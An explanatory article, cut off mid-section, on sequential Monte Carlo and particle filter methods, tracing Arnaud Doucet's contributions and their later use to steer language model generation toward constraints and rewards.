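# Arnaud Doucet's sequential Monte Carlo methods and their use in steering language models

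## Particle filters and the 2001 volume

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of algorithms for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. They build many candidate sequences in parallel, one step at a time. After each step they give every partial sequence, or particle, a weight, then copy the particles with high weights and drop those with low ones. Engineers and statisticians devised the method in the 1990s, largely to track moving objects from noisy measurements, and Arnaud Doucet did much to develop and organize it. Since 2023 other researchers have used it to steer language models toward output that obeys a rule or scores well on some measure, without retraining the models.

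### The problem

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, it supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text x is the product of these:

p0(x) = p0(x₁) · p0(x₂ | x₁) · … · p0(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

Sampling from p0, the base model, is easy. Suppose, though, that someone wants only texts that meet a condition, or wants good texts more often than the model produces them. They can write the wish down as a potential φ(x), a non-negative score: 1 or 0 for a rule that a text keeps or breaks, a graded number for a preference. The distribution they want is then

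σ(x) = p0(x) φ(x) / Z

where the normalising constant Z is the sum of p0(x) φ(x) over all possible texts. Among texts with equal potential, σ keeps the proportions of the base model, so the constraint does not cost fluency.

Z has too many terms to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just twenty tokens. The potential φ often depends on tokens that do not yet exist when the model produces the first one, such as those that determine whether a program runs or a couplet rhymes. Rejection sampling generates whole texts and discards the bad ones. For a yes-or-no potential, it gives exact samples from σ, but its success rate is Z, which may be tiny.

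Radar engineers had a version of the same problem in tracking aircraft, which *An Introduction to Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Doucet, de Freitas and Gordon, 2001) gives as its first example of inference from measurements that arrive over time. The aircraft's true state xₜ is hidden. A motion model f(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) describes how the aircraft moves, and a likelihood g(yₜ | xₜ) gives the probability of the radar reading yₜ if the aircraft is in state xₜ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole flight path given the readings is proportional to the product of all the f and g terms.

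| Tracking | Language model |
|---|---|
| hidden state at time t | token at position t |
| motion model f | next-token probabilities p0 |
| likelihood g of the readings | potential φ |
| overall probability of the readings | normalising constant Z |
| distribution of paths given the readings | target distribution σ |

Johansen (2023), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, writes filtering in this way, as a chain of transitions multiplied by potentials. Text generation differs in that each token depends on all the text before it, whereas the aircraft's next state depends only on its present one. This matters little because SMC can carry whole paths. The timing of the evidence matters more, because radar gives a new reading at every step, while a constraint on a text may give no information until the text is nearly done.

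### Doucet and ReST

Doucet has held posts at Melbourne, Cambridge, British Columbia and the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo, and held a chair of statistics at Oxford until 2024. He is now a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team on generative AI and works mainly on generative modelling. He was one of the fourteen co-authors, but not a core contributor, of *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Le Paine et al., 2023), which introduced a self-training method.

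ReST starts from a closely related distribution, though it contains no particle filter. The model generates many outputs for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. ReST then drops every output below a threshold, fine-tunes the model on the rest together with some of the original data, and repeats with a higher threshold or fresh outputs. This filtering is rejection sampling with a yes-or-no φ, so the remaining outputs follow σ, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce outputs like them. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which simplifies ReST, makes the connection explicit by weighting outputs by how likely they are to earn a high reward.

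On a German-to-English translation benchmark, Gulcehre and colleagues used ReST to raise the average reward from 70.9 for a supervised model to 77.8 with one round of generation, while online reinforcement learning reached 71.6 with more samples. The metric that scored the results had also filtered the training data, which inflates the scores, but human raters also judged ReST's translations better than the supervised model's. This line of work has since moved toward partial sequences. *ReST-RL* (2025) trains a model to estimate the value of an unfinished solution and uses the estimate to guide a tree search. SMC does its computation while the text is being generated and doesn't change the language model's parameters.

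### Importance sampling and its collapse

Importance sampling keeps every sample and corrects for the mismatch with weights. Draw N texts from some convenient distribution q, the proposal, which must give positive probability to every text that can occur under σ. Then give each text the importance weight

w(x) = p0(x) φ(x) / q(x)

A text that q produces too often gets a smaller weight. Dividing each weight by the total gives normalised weights W₁ … W_N, so the user never needs to know Z. The average of the unnormalised weights is an unbiased estimate of Z. When the proposal is the base model, p0 cancels and the weight is φ(x).

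The proposal can also work token by token, in which case the weight is a running product that gains one factor per step. After enough random factors, a few of the products are far larger than the rest. Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu (2000), in *On sequential Monte Carlo sampling methods for Bayesian filtering*, extended a theorem of Kong, Liu and Wong to show that the variance of the weights increases over time for any proposal of this kind. They report that in practice all but one of the normalised weights are close to zero after a few steps, so nearly all the computation goes into sequences with negligible weight.

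In *A Tutorial on Particle Filtering and Smoothing*, Doucet and Johansen (2008) give an example whose target is 1,000 independent normal variables with standard deviation 1. Their proposal has standard deviation 1.2, a decent match for any one variable. Without resampling, estimating the normalizing constant Z with a relative variance of 0.01 would take about 2 × 10²³ samples. With resampling at every step, their approximate formula gives about 5,000. The example favors resampling because the variables are independent, so a particle's past has no bearing on its future, whereas in text the earlier words affect what comes next.

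The same collapse occurs in a toy example with text. Suppose a text has twenty steps, and at each step the base model passes some test with probability 0.5, regardless of the earlier steps. On average, one full text in 1,048,576 passes all twenty tests, so a batch of 100 has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of containing even one success.

A particle filter instead applies the tests as the texts grow. About 50 of the 100 particles pass after the first step. The filter copies these at random until there are 100 again, extends each by one step, and tests again. About 50 pass at every step, including the last, and the whole run generates no more tokens than the 100 complete texts did. Repeated copying leaves the survivors with few distinct beginnings, so they are not independent. The method also helps only if there are tests along the way. If all twenty steps are tested only at the end, the weights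 stay equal until then, so resampling can't favor the texts that will pass, and each text's chance of passing is again one in a million.

### The bootstrap filter

Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, gave the basic algorithm, which they called the bootstrap filter. It starts with N particles from the initial distribution and repeats three operations:

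1. Extend each particle by passing it through the motion model, with fresh random noise for each. For a language model, this means drawing one more token from p0.
2. Weight each particle by the likelihood of the new measurement, then divide by the total. For text, the weight is a factor φₜ of the potential that depends on the tokens up to position t, and the product of all these factors must equal φ.
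3. Resample by drawing N times with replacement, choosing each particle with probability equal to its normalised weight. Every particle then starts the next round with weight 1/N.

The user needs only to simulate the motion and evaluate the likelihood at given points. The algorithm also estimates Z by multiplying together the average unnormalised weights from each step. Künsch (2013) notes in *Particle filters* that this estimate is exactly unbiased. In the toy case, the averages are all near 0.5 and their product is near one in 1,048,576.

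Gordon and colleagues compared their bootstrap filter with the extended Kalman filter, the standard method of the time, which approximates the distribution of the hidden state by a single bell curve. On a strongly nonlinear series of 50 steps, the true state fell inside the Kalman filter's 95% region only about 30% of the time. The bootstrap filter's estimate, with 500 particles, stayed close to the true state at most steps. In a second test, the bootstrap filter also located a target from compass bearings alone, where the Kalman filter lost it.

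The second test needed 4,000 particles and some extra tricks, including adding a small random jitter to the resampled values. The jitter addresses a weakness that the three authors recognized. When few particles fit the new measurement, resampling copies those few again and again, and without noise in the motion, all N may soon collapse to a single value. A language model supplies fresh randomness with each new token, but this repair does not carry over because nobody can jitter a token already in the text.

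Resampling has drawbacks even when it works. Künsch points out that an average over newly resampled particles always has a larger variance than the weighted average just before, and that the benefit appears only after further steps. Resampling can also discard a low-weight particle that might have gained a high weight later. This is a concern for text, because a clumsy opening can lead to a very good ending.

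### When to resample, and what to draw from

One way to limit the price is to resample only when the weights have become too uneven. The usual gauge, due to Kong, Liu and Wong, is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (W₁² + W₂² + … + W_N²)

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Take four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared weights sum to 0.52, so the effective sample size is 1/0.52, or about 1.92, and the four particles are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones. Doucet and Johansen give N/2 as the typical threshold for resampling. Here that is 2, so the effective sample size is just low enough for the algorithm to resample. The heaviest particle would get 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 copies on average, and systematic resampling, the most widely used scheme, guarantees two or three.

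The effective sample size is calculated only from the particles' weights. It returns to N, the number of particles, immediately after resampling, even if many of the particles are duplicates. It is also N before a constraint takes effect, even if every particle will later violate that constraint.

A better proposal makes the weights less uneven by using the new measurement when it extends each particle. The bootstrap filter uses the measurement only afterwards, to weight the particles. Doucet and colleagues show that, given a particle's past, the proposal with the least variance in the weights is the distribution of the next state given both the previous state and the new measurement, p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, yₜ). The particle's weight is then multiplied by p(yₜ | xₜ₋₁), which does not depend on the state drawn, so the draw adds no variance to the weights. They credit this proposal to Zaritskii, Svetnik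 and Shimelevich, who introduced it in 1975.

For continuous states, the weight factor is an integral that usually has no closed form, and much of the 2000 paper concerns ways to work around this. For a language model, it is a finite sum. The proposal picks token v with probability proportional to p0(v | prefix) · φₜ(prefix, v), and the weight factor is the sum of these products over the vocabulary. With a yes-or-no φₜ, this means masking the forbidden tokens. In the toy case, all 100 particles would pass every test with a factor of 0.5 per step, and so survive with equal weights. However, evaluating φₜ for tens of thousands of candidate tokens at every step can take a lot of computation. The proposal is also optimal for one step only, so a token that passes now may still leave no allowed continuation later.

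In simulations by Doucet and colleagues on a simple linear model, the optimal proposal mostly saved resampling steps. With 100 particles, they had to resample at 40% of the steps when they extended particles without using the new observation, and at 16% with the optimal proposal. The tracking error fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the exact solution. With 1,000 particles, both versions matched the exact solution. The case for the optimal proposal is stronger when each particle takes a lot of computation, such as its own run of a large language model.

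### The 2001 volume and the work before it

Most of these pieces are older than Doucet's work on them. Handschin and Mayne proposed Monte Carlo filtering in 1969, but Künsch observes that their method lacked resampling, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows very rapidly with the number of steps. In *An overview of existing methods and recent advances in sequential Monte Carlo*, Cappé, Godsill and Moulines suggest that slow computers also held the idea back, and they credit Gordon, Salmond and Smith with the first proper solution to collapsing weights.

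Others developed similar methods slightly earlier or soon afterwards. Pierre Del Moral and co-authors described the idea in technical reports from 1992 and 1993. In 2023, Johansen counted 44 citations for those reports and 11,029 for the bootstrap filter paper. In 1996, Del Moral also proved that the estimates converge to the right answer as the number of particles grows, supplying theory that the engineers lacked. Kitagawa published a similar filter in *Monte Carlo Filter and Smoother for Non-Gaussian Nonlinear State Space Models* (1996) and extended it to smoothing, which revises the estimates of past states using later measurements. Liu and Chen used the broader name in the title of *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Dynamic Systems* (1998) and contributed a resampling scheme with less random noise.

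By the end of the decade, several communities had much the same algorithm under different names. In a 2000 paper, Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu set out to bring them into one framework, and showed that many of the existing filters were the same procedure with different proposals. Doucet, de Freitas and Gordon then did this on a larger scale as editors of *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods in Practice* (2001), which has 26 chapters: an introduction that leads up to the bootstrap filter, two chapters of theory, eleven on improvements and twelve on applications. Del Moral, Kitagawa, Liu and Chen all wrote for it, as did David Salmond, another of the bootstrap filter's inventors. The applications include locating mobile robots, following shapes in video, guiding missiles toward moving targets, and detecting faults in marine diesel engines, but none involves text.

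It is hard to say how much of the field's later growth the volume caused. Johansen credits the 1993 paper with making the approach popular. The book brought the theory, the variants and worked applications together for newcomers, and Künsch was still referring readers to it for applications in 2013. Its methods dated faster, and Doucet himself, writing with Johansen in 2008, called the book "somewhat outdated".

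Doucet and Johansen's tutorial also states the method in the form that suits language models best. It treats the particle filter as one case of a general algorithm that samples in turn from distributions γₙ/Zₙ over longer and longer sequences. The user must be able to compute γₙ for any given sequence but need not know the normalizing constant Zₙ, and can choose intermediate distributions other than the obvious ones. For a text, γₙ can be the base model's probability of the first n tokens times any positive guess at how well they will turn out, provided that the final γₙ equals p0(x)φ(x).

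## Particle MCMC and weights that look ahead

In the general algorithm that Doucet and Johansen describe, each intermediate distribution covers a longer sequence than the one before. Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2006), in *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers*, had already dropped that requirement. Their distributions all cover the same space, for instance complete texts, and the user may choose any chain of them that starts somewhere easy and ends at the target. A common chain raises the potential to a growing power:

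γₖ(x) = p0(x) φ(x)^λₖ, with λₖ rising from 0 to 1

This distribution is the base model when λₖ is 0 and, after normalising, the target σ when λₖ is 1. Each particle is now a whole text. The algorithm weights and resamples the texts, then makes a random change to each one, such as redrawing a sentence, before moving to the next distribution. This particular chain does not help with a yes-or-no potential, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged.

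After several random changes to a particle, the algorithm usually can't compute how likely the particle was to reach its current state, which it would need to know to calculate ordinary importance weights. Del Moral and colleagues instead weight the old and new versions together, using a "backward" rule that gives a probability for the old version given the new one. *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2020) notes that working with pairs makes the weights more variable. In the simplest case, the changes preserve γₖ and the backward rule exactly reverses them. The weight factor is then φ(x)^(λₖ − λₖ₋₁), which the algorithm can calculate before it changes the text.

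Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the main alternative to SMC. An MCMC method keeps one sample at a time. It repeatedly proposes a new sample and accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the target distribution. In the long run the samples follow the target, but the chain explores slowly if the proposals are poor. SMC samplers use MCMC moves inside an SMC algorithm. Conversely, Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein (2010), in *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, used a whole SMC run to make each MCMC move.

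### A whole run as one proposal

They started from the problem that repeated resampling leaves fewer distinct beginnings among the particles' paths. After a long run, all the paths may share the same beginning, so the particles are a poor sample of whole paths even if their final states vary.

Particle MCMC needs much less from each run, namely a single path that comes roughly from the target. New beginnings come from new runs. The simplest version, particle independent Metropolis–Hastings, works as follows:

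1. Run SMC, draw one path with probability equal to its final normalised weight, and record Ẑ, the run's estimate of the normalising constant.
2. Run SMC again from scratch, draw one path, and record the new estimate.
3. Move to the new path with probability min(1, Ẑ_new / Ẑ_old). Otherwise keep the old path and its old estimate, and count that path once more.
4. Go back to step 2.

If the old estimate is 0.004 and the new one is 0.003, the chain moves with probability 0.75. If the new estimate is higher than the old one, it always moves.

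With one particle, resampling has no effect, and Ẑ is the importance weight of the path. If the proposal is the base model, that weight is φ(x), so the chain accepts a new text with probability φ(new)/φ(old), capped at 1, as in the ordinary Metropolis–Hastings rule. With very many particles, every estimate is close to Z, so the ratio of the new estimate to the old is close to 1 and the chain accepts almost every proposal.

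### Why the rule is exact for any number of particles

Deriving an acceptance rule usually requires the probability that the proposal mechanism produces a given path. For an SMC run, calculating that probability would require averaging over everything else the run might have done, which nobody can do. Andrieu and colleagues avoid the average by running the chain on a larger space, where each sample is a complete record of an SMC run: every particle's states, every choice of parent during resampling, and the choice of the final path. The probability of a particular record, q(run), is the product of the probabilities of its individual draws.

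They then define an artificial target σ̃ on the same space. To draw a record from σ̃, one would take a path from σ, place it in a randomly chosen slot among the N particles at each of the T steps, and generate the other particles by SMC with that path held fixed. Nobody can do this, since it requires an exact sample from σ to begin with, but by definition the chosen path in such a record has distribution σ.

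When one divides the two probabilities, the draws for all the other particles cancel:

σ̃(run) / q(run) = σ(x) / [N^T · ∏ₜ Wₜ · ∏ₜ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)]

Here x is the chosen path and Wₜ is its normalised weight at step t. Each Wₜ equals the unnormalised weight divided by N times the average weight at that step. The product of those averages is Ẑ. The product of the unnormalised weights and the proposal probabilities is p0(x)φ(x), which equals Zσ(x). Substituting these leaves

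σ̃(run) / q(run) = Ẑ / Z

The Metropolis–Hastings rule divides this ratio for the new run by the same ratio for the old run. The unknown Z cancels, leaving Ẑ_new / Ẑ_old. The chain converges to σ for any number of particles N, although N affects how often the chain moves.

This exactness holds only in the long run, and a short chain can still be far from σ. When a run happens to produce a very high Ẑ, the chain tends to reject later proposals and may repeat that run's path many times. More particles make such runs rarer, but Andrieu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the speed of convergence does not improve with N.

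The variance of Ẑ/Z is at most C(T)/N, where C(T) typically grows exponentially with the number of steps T, but only linearly if each step depends little on what came before. That assumption is reasonable for many physical systems, but it describes text poorly, because a name or a negation in the first sentence can determine what is acceptable a page later.

### Conditional SMC and particle Gibbs

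Each rejection discards a whole SMC run. Particle Gibbs sampling avoids rejections by including the current path in the next run. It uses conditional SMC, a version of SMC that fixes one path in advance and keeps it through every resampling step. The other N − 1 particles evolve as usual and may branch off from the fixed path. At the end, the sampler draws one of the N paths according to the final weights and fixes it for the next run.

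This works because it is Gibbs sampling on the enlarged space. Each step updates some of the unknowns while holding the rest fixed. Conditional SMC redraws everything in the record except the current path, and the final step redraws the choice of path given everything else. Both steps preserve σ̃. If an ordinary SMC run replaced conditional SMC, the chain would converge to the wrong distribution.

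Resampling tends to leave many particles descended from the guaranteed survivor. This is a drawback because the new path then often shares the survivor's beginning and differs only toward the end. For very long sequences, Andrieu and colleagues suggest updating one block at a time while keeping everything before and after it fixed.

### How well particle MCMC worked

Andrieu and colleagues tested the methods on a nonlinear series that Gordon, Salmond and Smith had used for the bootstrap filter. Each measurement depends on the square of the hidden state, so the state's sign is uncertain and the target distribution has many separate peaks. With 100 steps, the simplest sampler accepted 80% of its proposals when it used 2,000 particles and 27% when it used 200. Each iteration with 200 particles takes about a tenth of the computation, so the same total computation yields more than three times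 as many accepted moves. Andrieu and colleagues say that 200 particles and more iterations may be the better choice.

Acceptance was lower when the measurements were more precise. The particles came from the motion model alone, as in the bootstrap filter, and fewer of them fit a precise measurement.

A harder test had 500 steps and unknown noise levels. Particle Gibbs handles unknown parameters by alternating between drawing parameters given the path and drawing a path given the parameters. Particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings instead proposes new parameter values, runs SMC with them, and uses Ẑ in deciding whether to accept them. The authors compared both methods, using 5,000 particles, with a standard MCMC method that updates the hidden states one at a time, and gave all three about the same amount of computation.

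In most runs from typical random starting values, one-at-a-time updating got stuck around one peak and overestimated a noise level. The particle methods never got stuck there. The usual diagnostic did not reveal the problem, because successive parameter values from the stuck chain became uncorrelated reasonably fast. However, the particle methods needed at least 2,000 particles before correlations dropped sharply, and using more than 5,000 brought no further gain.

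These results favor particle MCMC over older MCMC methods but leave open whether it is better than plain SMC. Andrieu and colleagues do not consider the simplest version "on its own a serious competitor to standard SMC approximations", and recommend it mainly in combination with other MCMC moves. This caveat applies to someone who wants good text from a fixed model, with no unknown parameters to estimate. One large SMC run may then be a better use of computation than many small ones.

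### Particle Gibbs in diffusion language models

Dang, Han and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a different kind of language model in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*. A masked diffusion language model starts with a text that is all blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. A particle is a whole text with some blanks remaining, and a path is the series of drafts leading to the finished text. The potential is exp(r/β), where r is the reward for the text and β controls how strongly the reward counts.

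Their particle Gibbs sampler draws one path from a round according to the final weights, holds it fixed in the next round, and generates new paths alongside it by conditional SMC. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA and a separate reward model that can score unfinished solutions. With 16 particles in total, plain SMC solved 92.32% of the problems, and particle Gibbs solved 93.25% using two rounds of eight particles. Across the budgets they tested, the gain was 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

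An adaptive version gained 1.1 to 2.8 points. It starts from the model's most confident answer and runs further rounds only if the reward is below a threshold. It reached 90.07% with an average of 2.9 particles per problem, while SMC reached 88.55% with four. Part of this advantage probably comes from spending more computation on hard problems, which the SMC baseline did not do. Stopping as soon as an answer scores well also changes the distribution of the outputs, so the guarantee of convergence to σ does not cover this version. Even for the fixed version, Dang and colleagues' proof assumes that the expected reward of unfinished texts is known exactly, but in practice they have to estimate it.

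With few particles and a single round, particle Gibbs can do worse than SMC, because the fixed path takes up one of the particles. When Dang and colleagues steered a smaller diffusion model toward grammatical sentences, SMC succeeded 91.7% of the time with four particles and particle Gibbs 77.3%. With 64 particles, SMC succeeded 97.5% of the time and particle Gibbs 99.1%.

### The optimal twist

Repeating a run does not help resampling when a constraint applies only to the finished text and the weights stay equal until then. The remedy is to weight each unfinished text by the potential that it can be expected to earn. The ideal version of this weight is the optimal twist function:

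ψ*ₜ(x₁ … xₜ) = E[φ(x) | x₁ … xₜ]

The expectation is over all the ways the base model might complete the text. For a yes-or-no constraint, ψ*ₜ is the probability that a completion satisfies it.

To see why this is the right function, add up the target probability σ(x) = p0(x)φ(x)/Z over every possible ending. The result is the probability of a beginning under the target:

σ(x₁ … xₜ) = p0(x₁ … xₜ) ψ*ₜ(x₁ … xₜ) / Z

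Dividing by the same expression for t − 1 gives the probability of the next token:

σ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = p0(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · ψ*ₜ(x₁ … xₜ) / ψ*ₜ₋₁(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A sampler that knew ψ* could thus write a text from σ one token at a time, without ever discarding anything. Since these probabilities must add up to 1, the twist also obeys a recursion that runs backward from the end:

ψ*_T(x) = φ(x)

ψ*ₜ₋₁(x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σᵥ p0(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ψ*ₜ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁, v)

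Suppose the base model begins a text with word A 90% of the time and word B 10% of the time. Of the texts that begin with A, 1% meet some constraint at the end, and of those that begin with B, 50% do. The optimal twist is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B, and Z is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. Under the target, a text begins with B with probability 0.05/0.059, or about 85%. A method that checks only whether a word is allowed now would still begin with A 90% of the time.

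In practice, the sampler has to use an approximation ψ. It draws the next token v with probability proportional to p0(v | prefix) ψₜ(prefix, v), and multiplies the particle's weight by

Σᵥ p0(v | prefix) ψₜ(prefix, v) / ψₜ₋₁(prefix)

If ψ₀ is 1 and the final twist is φ, these weights correct for errors in the approximation, as long as ψ is positive wherever ψ* is. With the optimal twist, the first factor is Z and all the later ones are 1, so the particles have equal weights and even a single particle gives an exact sample and the exact value of Z. But at the start of the text the optimal twist is Z itself, so computing the optimal twist in full is at least as hard as the original problem.

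Statisticians knew this function from tracking, where it is the probability of the current and all later measurements given the current state. They call it the backward information filter. *Efficient Likelihood-based Estimation via Annealing for Dynamic Structural Macrofinance Models* (2022) cites 2010 work by Briers, Doucet and Maskell for this filter. The word "twist" comes from Whiteley and Lee, who studied particle filters with proposals of this form in *Twisted particle filters* (2014).

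### Learning the twist from repeated runs

Heng, Bishop and colleagues (2017), in *Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo*, a paper that Doucet co-wrote, gave a way to learn an approximate twist. The algorithm starts with a twist of 1 everywhere, which means ordinary SMC, and proceeds in rounds:

1. Run SMC with the current twist and store the particles.
2. Go backward from the last step. At each step, use the recursion to calculate what the correction to the twist should be at the stored particles, and fit a simple function to the logarithms of these values by least squares.
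3. Multiply the current twist by the fitted correction, and run SMC again.

Apart from a constant, the logarithms of the new weights are the fitting errors with their signs reversed. Uneven weights therefore show where the twist is still wrong, and the next round fits a correction to the remaining error. In their examples, a few rounds were enough.

Heng and colleagues applied this to 3,000 measurements of neural activity. The bootstrap filter's effective sample size fell below 20% of the number of particles whenever the activity changed abruptly. They then estimated two unknown parameters with particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings, using each method to supply Ẑ. Controlled SMC with 128 particles and three rounds of learning took about as long as the bootstrap filter with 5,529 particles, but its better twists made particle MCMC about five times as efficient. For one parameter, 100,000 steps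 of the chain were equivalent to about 20,973 independent samples with controlled SMC and 4,356 with the bootstrap filter, and for the other, 13,235 and 2,442.

The method also works with the chains of distributions that Del Moral and colleagues introduced. On a 900-dimensional model of where pine saplings grow in a Finnish forest, its estimates of the logarithm of Z had a variance 372 times smaller than those from annealed importance sampling, an older method, for a similar amount of computation.

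Both examples suited the method because the hidden states were continuous numbers and a quadratic function approximated the logarithm of the twist well. Unfinished texts have no such simple description, so a twist for language needs a neural network or some other flexible function. Sampling from the base model's probabilities times the twist is easier, since normalizing them takes only a sum over the vocabulary, as with the one-step optimal proposal.

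### Iterative twists in diffusion language models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended repeated learning to masked diffusion models. Their twist is a small neural network that adjusts the probabilities of the words that could fill each blank. After each SMC run, they train it to make the highly weighted paths more likely. When the current sampler is far from the target, a few paths have nearly all the weight and training becomes unstable. They therefore raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes them more even. They choose the power to keep the new distribution within a set KL divergence of the current one, so the twist moves toward the target in limited steps.

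Wang and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity under GPT-2, which is lower when GPT-2 assigns the text higher probability. The unsteered model scored 104.4, plain SMC with 48 particles scored 36.7, and three rounds of the new method with 16 particles each reached 29.8. However, only the new method had a reward for grammar. When they gave SMC a similar mixed reward, it reached 31.1, so about four fifths of the apparent advantage came from the reward. The comparison also counts only the paths generated, not the 120 training updates in each round.

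The steered texts were also less varied. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.919 for the unsteered model, 0.820 for SMC with the mixed reward and 0.774 for the new method. Some loss of variety is expected, because a target that favors high rewards is narrower than the base model.

When Wang and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen2.5, to score perplexity, SMC without the grammar reward sometimes produced strings of broken words and repeated years that still scored well. If the potential rewards such strings, they can have a high probability under σ, and a more accurate sampler would not remove them.

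## Enforcing constraints: Lew et al. and later work

Many constraints on text are rules that a program can check, such as a grammar or a limit on word length. Nonsense is less likely to score well under such rules than under a learned reward. Particle filters were used in language processing before anyone applied them to large language models. Börschinger and Johnson used one in 2011 to divide text into words, and Lin and Eisner published *Neural particle smoothing for sampling from conditional sequence models* in 2018. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, including Eisner, count both among the precursors of their 2025 paper, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*.

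### A generator and a step potential

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, gave a general recipe for steering a large language model with SMC. A task consists of a starting text s₀ and two functions for each step t:

- The generator Mₜ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) draws the next version of the text given the current one, usually by adding a token. Once the text ends, it no longer changes.
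- The step potential Gₜ(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) gives that step a non-negative score.

If each text can arise in only one way, as when every step adds one token, the two functions define this distribution over finished texts:

P(x) = (1/Z) · ∏ₜ Mₜ(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) · Gₜ(sₜ₋₁, sₜ)

P, which Lew and colleagues call the posterior, is the target distribution σ in another notation. SMC extends the particles with Mₜ, weights them with Gₜ and resamples. A step can add more than one token. To fill the blanks in a template, for example, the generator adds a random number of tokens followed by the next fixed fragment, and the potential measures how probable that fragment is under the model after the words in the blank.

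Different pairs of functions can define the same target. For a yes-or-no constraint, Lew and colleagues describe two:

| | Generator Mₜ | Step potential Gₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Draw freely | the base model's next-token probabilities | 1 if some acceptable text begins this way, otherwise 0 |
| Mask | the same probabilities, limited to allowed tokens and rescaled | the total probability that the base model gave the allowed tokens |

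The second pair uses the variance-minimising proposal from the particle filter literature. It still needs its potential, even though the mask already enforces the rule, because the sampler would otherwise have the wrong target.

### Masking and conditioning

Most software for constrained generation uses the mask alone. Lew and colleagues show how this can fail, using a rule against words of more than five letters. After the prompt "The Fed says", masking produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The token "mortg" has five letters, so the mask allowed it. The mask then blocked the natural continuation, "age", and left only tokens to which the model gave a very low probability. SMC steering produced a fluent sentence that began "it will buy $100B in debt per month."

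A variant of the earlier optimal-twist example shows the size of the error. The base model again begins with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, but an acceptable ending now follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The mask blocks neither token, so masked sampling still begins with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces an acceptable ending.

Under the target, each token should begin half of the texts, because 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 both equal 0.09. Their sum is Z = 0.18.

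The step potentials restore that share. Of 100 particles, about 90 begin with A. At the next step the mask leaves them only 0.1 of the model's probability, so each gets a weight of 0.1, for a total of 9. The ten that begin with B get 0.9 each, also a total of 9. Resampling therefore chooses A and B equally often, and the average weight, 0.18, is the correct value of Z. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to 36. The correction also needs several particles, because with only one, resampling has no alternatives to choose from and the particle would still begin with A 90% of the time. The optimal twist would have applied the factors 0.1 and 0.9 before the first draw, but the step potentials apply them one step later.

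An evaluation that only counts acceptable texts would miss this error entirely, because masking produces an acceptable text every time.

Beam search, another common method, also keeps several partial texts but looks for the single most probable text. That favors short texts, because the probability of longer ones is spread over a huge number of variants. With a wide beam, Lew and colleagues got the completion "no". The model gives that completion a probability of about 1 in 125,000, which is still higher than the probability of any particular long completion.

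### The first sampler for large language models

Lew and colleagues changed how the standard algorithm extends and resamples particles. Ordinary resampling makes identical copies, which waste computation if they then draw the same next token. Their version makes K copies of every unfinished particle, extends each copy independently, and reduces this larger pool to N, choosing each member at most once. Members above a certain weight are always kept, with their weights unchanged. The others are kept with probability proportional to their weights, and all of those kept receive the same new weight. This keeps the estimate of Z unbiased.

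The second change is a shared cache. Particles often begin with the same tokens, so the program keeps a tree of the model's internal results for every token and runs the model only on new branches. Lew and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as beam search. They also released LLaMPPL, a programming library in which the user writes a short program that extends a text and states conditions on it. The library derives Mₜ and Gₜ from the program and runs the sampler.

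Lew and colleagues' one quantitative test was prompt intersection, finding a completion that is likely under two prompts. One version proposed tokens from the first prompt, "My favorite writer is probably", and used the second prompt only for weighting. The other proposed tokens in proportion to the product of their probabilities under both prompts. They ran each setting ten times and averaged log Ẑ, the logarithm of the estimated normalising constant. This average can't exceed log Z, and the gap is at least the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the target, so a higher average is better. Proposing from both prompts gave a higher average than proposing from one.

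The workshop paper by Lew et al. established the method, but it had no benchmarks to show how much the method helps on practical tasks. The method learns no twist functions, so the user has to supply any lookahead through the generator and the potentials. The framework comes from a 2004 book by Pierre Del Moral, Doucet's co-author on SMC samplers, and the resampling scheme is close to one by Fearnhead and Clifford (2003). Lew et al. cite nothing by Doucet, so his influence on their work is indirect.

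### Checks that are too slow for a mask

Testing the whole vocabulary at every step is feasible for a grammar, but not for a check that runs a program. Loula and colleagues therefore separated fast checks from slow ones. Fast checks go into the mask, with the weight correction described above. Slow checks run once on each particle after it is extended, and the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by the ratio of its new score to its old one. The sampler resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, and for Python code it extends the particles one line at a time.

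They tested the method in four domains:

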